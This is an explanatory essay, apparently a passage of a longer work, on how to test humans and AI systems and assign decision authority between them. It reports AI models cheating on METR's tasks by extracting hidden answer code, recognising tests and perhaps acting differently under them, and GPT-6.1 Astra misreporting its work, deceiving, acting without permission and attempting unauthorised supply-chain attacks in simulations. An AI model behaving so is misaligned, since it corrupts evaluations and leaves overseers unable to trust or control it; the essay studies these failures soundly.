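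D'Amour gives a formula for the distance between those limits when there is one group of human deciders. If a bad loan costs 1 and refusing a good borrower costs *l*, the distance is (1 + *l*) times the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would have approved. Suppose there are 100 such people among 1,000 applicants, and *l* is 0.5. If all 100 would have defaulted, the AI does 100 units worse than the officers on these cases. If all would have repaid, it does 50 units better. Unless the AI or the officers did clearly better on the other 900 cases, the lender can't say which is more competent.

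Combining the results from both halves of Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial narrows the limits. A lender can go further by lending to a random sample of the applicants its officers refuse. This costs some money but reveals the missing outcomes. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing a random sample of the defendants its judges consider dangerous.

### What counts as the AI system

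A language model runs inside other software, which testers call a harness, that controls what the model sees, what it can keep from earlier steps and which tools it can use. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on the same private set of ARC-AGI-3 environments with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower cost.

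The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news stories, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the lower score came from the Standard harness.

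ARC Prize publishes both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. An organisation choosing between its staff and an AI system should test the complete system it would use, including its tools and settings. If it later changes the harness, it can't assume the old score still holds.

### Success by cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected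 answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating runs.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

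METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and there were few to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

Counting cheating as failure is right for the competence rule, because competence includes staying within the authority granted. It may even be too lenient. A contractor who reports that a job can't be done delays the client, but one who fakes the safety certificate creates a danger the client doesn't know about. The loss function should penalize the second more heavily. However, the 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut had been closed.

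### Behaving differently under test

People may take more care when an examiner is watching, which is one reason to judge staff by records of their ordinary work. Language models may also be able to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell them apart. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

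The ability to tell test prompts from real ones seems to be present inside models as well as in their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, and it separated the two kinds of prompt better than chance in every model.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and the evidence on whether recognition changes their behaviour is mixed. They cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals connected with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises work that points the other way. In one study of 25 models, only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point depending on whether they appeared to be observed. Another study found that models that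 mentioned being tested behaved much like those that didn't.

Even a small effect could matter when the candidates are almost equally competent. If the benefits system's error rate were one percentage point higher in real use than under test, it would lose half its advantage over the staff. A larger sample would not help, because every case in the test would have the same bias.

A better remedy is to make the test resemble real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with simulated deployments. By three measures, signs of test awareness in the simulations were within 2.6 times their rate in real use, much closer than in the traditional tests. Simulation reduces the problem, but it can't rule out that a model will behave differently in the rare situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

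### Staying within the authority granted

A system can become more skilful without becoming better at respecting limits. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex work with less human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

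Some of these faults may come from a useful quality. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour. A test that rewards only finished tasks would favour the persistent model.

The measurement can penalize overstepping like any other error, or it can set a limit on overstepping that no amount of skill can offset. OpenAI did something closer to the second when it held the model back for missing its standard. A limit is safer when nobody can reliably estimate the damage, as with a system that can reach outside computers.

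A good score on one test of this kind may not carry over to another. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they rely on. Tests of whether a system stays within its authority therefore have to use the kind of work it would actually do, and have to be repeated for each new version. The number of trials also matters, because a model that never oversteps in 300 trials could still do so about once in every 100.

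### Decisions with no agreed right answer

In each of these tests, someone had decided what counts as success. Many public decisions mix a question of fact with a question of value, and a tester can check only the answer to the question of fact. In a bail hearing, the question of fact is how likely the defendant is to commit a crime if released, and the question of value is how much crime prevention would justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

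In Kleinberg and colleagues' results, the same predictions could support a policy with up to 24.7% less crime, one with up to 41.9% fewer people in jail, or something in between. The algorithm's skill at ranking defendants gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. A legislature could decide how much additional jailing is justified to prevent a given amount of crime, and the court could then compare judges and algorithms by that standard.

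The separation is rarely complete. Someone has to decide which crimes count and whether shoplifting matters as much as assault, and those choices determine what the algorithm learns to predict. *Judging facts, judging norms* points to a related mistake by developers of systems meant to support human judgment. They tend to assume that a system should predict the facts of a case, such as what a video contains, when the task is to judge whether those facts break a rule. People who agree on what a video contains can still disagree about whether it is indecent.

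The philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that algorithms are ill-suited to resolving political questions. One argument for this view is that an algorithm needs a defined problem and a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. In politics, people often disagree about both, and more data or faster computers wouldn't settle those disagreements. A city deciding whether to spend its surplus on a hospital or a tax cut can get better forecasts of what each would do, but it still has to decide how to weigh a shorter wait for surgery against a lower tax bill. If Innerarity is right, no test could show who decides such questions best, so the competence rule couldn't be applied to them.

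Someone who believes moral competence is measurable could answer that developers already measure parts of it. OpenAI's tests in 2026 covered deception and overstepping, which are moral failings in a person. A decider that doesn't treat like cases alike is a poor choice whatever one's politics, and testers can check for this too, for example by changing only a claimant's religion and seeing whether the decision changes.

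These measurements limit Innerarity's claim but don't refute it. They work because nearly everyone who delegates a task wants a truthful report, and nearly everyone agrees that religion is irrelevant to a benefit claim. They can rule out a dishonest or inconsistent decider, but two deciders could do well on all of them and still disagree about the hospital and the tax cut.

A tester might then ask a panel of citizens or ethicists to grade the answers. A high grade shows that the panel approves of a decider's judgments. A different panel might prefer the other decider, so the choice of panel largely determines the result, much as the choice of weights in the loss function did. The city could use such a test to find out which system best predicts what its residents would choose, provided it treats the winner as a good forecaster of their values. Whether the forecast should replace their vote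 depends on who has the right to decide, which the test doesn't measure.

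## From measured competence to an assignment of authority

The competence rule can give authority over a class of cases to a group as well as to an individual. For example, a person and a machine could vote on every case or divide the cases between them. The individual that does best in a test should decide the whole class alone only if no such arrangement does better.

### Weighing votes by competence

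Suppose each judge in a group answers yes or no. Judge *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, whichever answer is correct, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Suppose some judges vote yes and the rest vote no. If yes is correct, the probability of exactly these votes is the product of *p* for every yes voter and 1 − *p* for every no voter. If no is correct, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

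(product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the no voters).

Yes is the better answer when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each judge's vote gets the weight

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give this as the rule that is right most often. A judge who does no better than a coin gets a weight of zero.

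One judge should decide alone only if their weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. If an AI system is judging alongside two people who are each right 70% of the time, each person's weight is 0.85 using natural logarithms, so the AI should decide alone only if its weight exceeds their total of 1.69.

- If the AI is right 90% of the time, its weight is 2.20, and it should decide alone. A majority vote would be right only 86.8% of the time. That is 0.90 × 0.91 for the cases where the AI is right and at least one person agrees, plus 0.10 × 0.49 for those where both people correctly outvote it.
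- If the AI is right 80% of the time, its weight is 1.39, and the two people should be able to outvote it. The majority is right 82.6% of the time.

The AI's accuracy must exceed about 84.5% for it to do better alone than as one vote in three. Below that, it can be clearly better than either person and still do worse alone.

Although a judge's weight depends only on her own competence, her influence also depends on who else is in the group. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best one should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, and the best judge loses sole authority even though she is as good as before. In another example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Either of the best two alone would be right 90% of the time, a simple majority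 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote does better because it follows the best two when they agree and the majority of the other three when the best two disagree.

The best decision rule changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the AI at 90% and the two people at 70% are deciding whether damaged bridges can reopen. Half of these bridges are unsafe, and reopening an unsafe one is 20 times as bad as keeping a safe one closed. If the AI and one person vote to reopen and the other person objects, there is a 10% chance that the bridge is unsafe, which is too high. If all three vote to reopen, the chance is 2%, which is low enough. The best rule is therefore to reopen only when everyone agrees, so the AI should not decide alone even at 90%. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is a simple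 majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a rule biased towards one answer, like the unanimity rule in this example.

All of this assumes someone knows the values of *p*. Berend and Sapir, in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability of the expert and majority rules*, call that assumption very restrictive. If the AI got 90 of 100 test cases right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 83% to 94%. At some accuracies in that range, the majority would do better than the AI.

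### Judges who make the same mistakes

The two people in the example may have had the same training and miss the same things. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong in 9% of cases. More generally, if they are both wrong in a share *s* of cases, they are both right in a share 0.4 + *s*. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs. When the two people outvote it, they correct a mistake in 0.2 × (0.4 + *s*) of cases and introduce one in 0.8 × *s*. The two rates are equal when *s* is 13.3%. If *s* is higher, the AI should decide alone, even though everyone's individual accuracy is unchanged. If the two people always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

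Shapley and Grofman suggest treating judges with related mistakes as a bloc. The bloc reaches its own answer by whatever rule suits it best, and that answer then gets a single weight based on the bloc's accuracy.

Consulting several AI systems may not give an organisation independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was still wrong on some of these because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

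Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helps when the mistakes overlap this much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tried it on a panel of models that graded answers. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%, still about 22 points below what independent mistakes would have allowed. Taking only the best model from each family didn't make the panel more diverse, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Choosing the most accurate models for a committee is therefore likely to bring together models that make the same mistakes.

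People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters. An organisation therefore has a reason to keep a less accurate person on a panel of AI models, if her mistakes really are different from theirs.

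Correlation between advisers matters most for the rare case in which all of them are wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, the chance that all were wrong was about 1 in 20 million. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 in the simulation's underlying variables, the chance rose to about 1 in 67. Someone who treated unanimous advice from such a correlated panel as nearly certain would greatly underestimate the risk of error.

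Knowing how often each judge is right is therefore not enough. Even knowing how confident each one is may not be. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each estimate the chance that a patient has an infection:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Infected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both are calibrated. When either one gives patients an 80% chance of infection, 80% of them are infected, and the same holds for 40%. Each judges 75 patients correctly. Following whoever is more confident gives the right answer for only 60, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two estimates has the same result.

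Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning deciders' calibrated estimates into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate decider, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The rule may still switch to another decider who is completely certain. They suggest that one party could therefore hold the authority while the other only corrects obvious mistakes.

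The theorem assumes that nobody knows how the deciders' answers relate to one another and to the truth. Someone who had the table could say "not infected" whenever the two disagree and be right about 90 patients. A tester who wants to combine deciders should therefore record what each one said about the same cases and what turned out to be true. If the tester has only separate accuracy figures, it is safer to give every case to the best single decider.

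### Deferring case by case

A joint record can also show that the AI is better at some cases and a person at others. Suppose an organisation has 800 routine cases and 200 rare ones. The AI is right on 97% of the routine cases and 72% of the rare ones, and a person is right on 88% of each.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Rare cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 704 | 176 | 880 |
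| The AI | 776 | 144 | 920 |
| The AI for routine cases, the person for rare ones | 776 | 176 | 952 |

Giving the whole class of cases to the AI because it has the better overall record leads to 32 avoidable mistakes. Under deferral, the AI passes a case to the person when she is more likely to get it right.

The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Sending a rare case to the person raises the chance of a right answer by 16 percentage points, and sending her a routine one lowers it by 9. If the sorting sends her 160 rare cases, it can also send her up to 284 routine ones by mistake before the organisation would do better with the AI alone.

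Machine-learning researchers have developed a method, called learning to defer, that finds the split from data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier *h*, which answers cases, together with a "rejector" *r*, which is 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if it doesn't. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, where the person would answer *m*, the training aims to minimise

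*L* = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × 1{*m* ≠ *y*}].

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. *L* is therefore the share of cases that the pair gets wrong. The best rejector defers whenever

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ the highest P(*y* = *k* | *x*) for any answer *k*,

which means whenever the person's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as that of the best answer available from *x*. The person may well have the higher chance, because she may know things that aren't in *x*.

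Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" in cases that the person got right. This requires past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct one.

The most accurate standalone AI may not be the best one to work beside a person. It is simpler to train the classifier first and then add the rejector, which sorts cases between the classifier and the person, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier can learn only simple patterns. In their example, a person is always right about the larger of two groups. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the person and learn the smaller one well.

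Newer work no longer assumes that the person performs equally well all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system checks whether the person's recent answers were right and defers to her less when she is doing badly. In the example above, an 11-point drop would leave the person ahead on rare cases, by 77% to 72%, but a 17-point drop would not. Mou and colleagues used simulated experts, so their results show that the system can follow such changes, but not how tired radiologists would respond to it.

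People also have limited time. If the person can take only 100 of the 200 rare cases, the total falls from 952 to 936. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy is then to defer only if the expected loss from an AI mistake exceeds the combined loss from using the expert's time and delaying the other cases in the queue. The accuracy below which the system should hand over a case therefore changes with the backlog.

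Saketos and colleagues also address a version of the selective labels problem. In their model, the system learns whether an AI answer was right only if an expert reviews the case. If it becomes confident too early, it stops sending such cases for review and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the AI is about as unreliable as the evidence allows, so it sends more cases for review while evidence is scarce.

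Whoever controls which cases go to a person and which stay with the system has much of the real authority over the results. A person may have the final say on every case that reaches her, but she can't correct the cases that don't. An organisation that uses deferral should therefore decide who sets the sorting rule and who checks the cases that no person reviewed.

### Replacing one's own view or adding to it

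Philosophers have debated a similar question about belief. If a doctor disagrees with a system that is usually right, should she replace her opinion with its verdict or weigh the two together?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the first answer "AI preemptionism". Linda Zagzebski defended this kind of view about human experts. The main argument for it is based on track records and parallels the case for the clerk following the benefits system. If the system has a better record than the doctor, she will be wrong more often than right when she departs from its verdict, so she should simply adopt that verdict.

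Lange rejects this and defends a "total evidence" view, in which the doctor treats the system's verdict as a weighty reason and adds it to the ones she already has. He argues that a system can overlook something she knows, and that its success makes people assume it has already considered everything. If the system gives no reasons, she also has nothing to replace the reasoning she gave up. And if it has a systematic bias, people who have set their own judgment aside will have difficulty noticing it.

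A simple case shows how much the two views differ. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under the log-odds rule, her opinion never changes the answer, because its weight is 0.85 and the system's is 2.20, but it does change how confident she should be. If they agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time, and if they disagree, the system is right only about 79% of the time. A preemptionist would be 90% confident either way. The difference matters if the doctor can order another test when the risk of a mistake is high.

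Her opinion can be a degree of belief instead of a yes or a no. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the log-odds result to this and other kinds of input. But she should write her opinion down before reading the system's answer, because adding an opinion formed afterwards counts some of the same evidence twice.

The argument from track records fails when the doctor knows something specific that the system doesn't. If the record says that a patient takes a blood thinner and he has just told her that he stopped, her usual 70% is a poor guide to how reliable she is about him. Lange's account makes room for this. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

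- The question is outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- She has independent evidence that it plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she should defer. In ordinary cases this comes close to preemptionism, so most of the dispute is about how often the exceptions apply.

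A preemptionist can reply that people think they have special evidence far more often than they do. An organisation can check this by treating disagreements as a separate decision class. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one side of each disagreement is right. If the doctor is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, letting her overrule the system improves the results. If she is right in 30, the system's answer should stand unless she can identify a narrower set of cases in which she does better. Her overall accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because she could be worse than the system on average and still be right in most of the cases where she objects.

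Someone who weighs all the evidence can still carry out a decision they think is wrong, as the clerk at the benefits office does. She can report her doubts, and the office can use them when it reviews the assignment of authority.

One can also correct a verdict before using it. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Someone who has to use its answers unchanged may reasonably ignore it, but someone who subtracts the usual error gets a good forecast. Their algorithm learns such corrections while learning which experts are worth consulting. On four sets of test data, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. A decider with a poor record may therefore be a valuable adviser if its mistakes are predictable, even though it should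 not have authority.

### Authority as a reason to work

Each of these methods takes the deciders' competence as given, although how hard people work may depend on whether they have authority. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. A principal, such as the owner of a haulage firm, gives either an employee or an AI the right to decide.

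One option is best for the firm and another is best for the employee. In the paper's example, a long-haul truck driver might prefer a route through a friend's town. Doing nothing is worth zero. As in the original model, nobody knows at the start which option is which, but an AI now searches in place of the boss. Its search succeeds with probability *E*, which everyone knows, and if it succeeds, the AI picks the option that is best for the firm. The employee still succeeds with probability *e*, which depends on how much effort he chooses to make.

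The principal first assigns authority, and then the employee decides how hard to work. Whoever lacks authority reports what they have learned to the one who has it, who then makes the choice. If the one with authority has learned nothing, they follow the other's recommendation.

Let the firm's favourite be worth *B* to the firm and the employee's favourite be worth α*B*. The firm can then expect

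- *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the employee has authority, and
- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI has it.

Suppose *B* is 100 and α is 0.9, so the firm loses only 10 when the driver takes his favourite route. The driver values his favourite at 0.8 and the firm's at 0.4, and his effort *e* lowers his payoff by *e*²/2. The AI finds the best route 60% of the time.

If the AI has authority, the driver's work matters only in the 40% of cases where the AI fails. His expected gain from learning is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so he chooses an *e* of 0.32. If he has authority, learning always gets him his favourite, worth 0.8. If he doesn't learn, he can expect only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from the AI's choice, so he gains 0.56 by learning and chooses an *e* of 0.56.

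| Arrangement | Driver's chance of learning | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has authority and the AI advises | 56% | 76.8 |
| The AI has authority and the driver advises | 32% | 71.5 |
| The firm has no AI | 80% | 72.0 |

The firm should give authority to the driver, even though the AI finds the answer more often and picks the better route when it does. If he worked just as hard without authority, giving it to the AI would be the better choice, worth 80.2. Testing the driver while he is in charge therefore can't show how useful he would be as an adviser. The firm has to compare whole arrangements, including the effort each would produce.

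With these numbers, the AI should have authority once it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. More generally in the model, the AI should always have authority if *E* is at least α.

In the model, the firm also has a reason to limit the AI's reliability. With an AI that succeeds 30% of the time, the firm can expect 70.8 if the driver has authority and 65.3 if the AI does. Both are less than the 72 it gets with no AI, because the AI's occasional successes don't make up for the effort the driver stops making. In this range of reliability, a firm might rationally refuse to pay for a small improvement, or even use a less reliable AI than it could.

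Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a principal might choose. A "replacement" AI has authority, while an "augmentation" AI advises a person who has it. The principal wants either of these to perform as well as possible. An "unreliable" AI also has authority, but the principal makes it less reliable than it could be so that people keep looking for answers. An "antagonistic" AI advises the employee, and the principal biases it towards choices the employee dislikes so that he has a reason to find a better one himself.

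The last two depend heavily on what the model leaves out. Athey and colleagues consider only who has authority, not pay or other incentives. A firm that could reward the driver for useful information might get the same effort without making its AI worse. The model also treats the employee's effort as a response to his own payoff, but a doctor may work hard because she cares about her patients. Finally, the model includes only gains and losses to the principal and the employee. If a hospital deliberately used a less reliable system to keep its doctors alert, the system's mistakes would harm some patients, and the hospital would have to show them that the extra alertness prevented more harm than the worse system caused.

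## Evidence on humans, AI systems and the two together

In theory, a person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, if each corrects some of the other's mistakes. To test this, researchers need to measure the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair on the same task. Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas since the 1950s, but many studies of AI advice test only whether it helps the person who receives it.

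### People who take advice from AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results to analyse.

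Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured errors or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If pairs score 75 on average and people alone score 70, with a standard deviation of 10, *g* is 0.5.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
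|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing the pair with the human alone is useful where law or ethics rules out full automation. The competence rule requires comparing the pair with every other available decider, so it needs the comparison with the better of the two.

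In a decision task, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Pairs did significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance because there were only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

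Only three of the experiments split a decision into parts and assigned each part in advance. The average *g* was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether dividing the work helps.

The averages are also a poor guide to any particular workplace. Almost 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only part of it. The experiments predate the current generation of AI systems. If AI has since overtaken people at more of these tasks, pairs will probably now fall short of the AI alone more often, based on the last row of the table.

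### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Someone who takes advice can go wrong by following bad advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting good advice, which they call under-reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that gave people AI advice on several tasks, using the same design and an equally accurate AI. The results differed greatly between two of the tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
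|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would get 730 right, and a person and the AI together would get 690. They could have got 730 if the person had accepted all the AI's advice, so people must have rejected good advice 40 more times than they rejected bad advice. With the birds, people's changes to the AI's answers produced a net gain of 170 correct answers.

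Over-reliance alone can't make a pair worse than its AI, because a person who follows every piece of advice does as well as the AI. A pair does worse than its AI only when the person rejects too much good advice. It does worse than the person alone only if she gives up right answers because of bad advice more often than she corrects wrong ones because of good advice. An organisation should find out which problem it has before trying to fix it. Training staff to be more sceptical of the AI could help where they over-rely on it, but it would probably have made the hotel results worse.

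Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The bird result supports this. If people had overruled the AI at random, the pair's accuracy would have been between 73% and 81%, so to reach 90% they must have had some ability to tell when the AI was likely to be wrong. The hotel result is weaker evidence, because 69% lies between the two individual scores and random overruling could have produced it.

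Having the AI explain its advice or state its confidence may not help much, though these are the most obvious remedies. Across the experiments, human-AI pairs did no better or worse on average when the AI did either.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail decisions are a higher-stakes test than hotel reviews. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail and could override it. Its data cover a US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that had not advised them.

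When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate some of this because of the selective labels problem. The result comes from one city, so the share of good judges could differ elsewhere.

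A court that took the result seriously might allow overrides only from judges whose past overrides turned out well. But some judges will have good records by luck. Suppose a court has 100 judges, 10 of whom are good at overriding, and uses a test that good judges pass 80% of the time and the rest pass 5% of the time. About 8 good judges would pass, along with 4 or 5 of the others, so more than a third of those who passed wouldn't deserve the authority. If everyone who passed had to pass again on later cases, about 6 of the good judges would remain and almost none of the others.

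Judges may also follow algorithms for reasons other than accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

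*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who were running for re-election. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed, so following the algorithm more closely did little for public safety.

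These findings make it harder to measure how well a person and an AI system perform together. A court that tested its judges with the algorithm in a non-election year could get a different result in an election year, even if neither the algorithm nor the judges' skill had changed.

### AI that decides how many people look

In the bail cases, the judge and the algorithm each assessed the whole case. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement for breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for them.

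*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

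| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. News outlets such as ecancer reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

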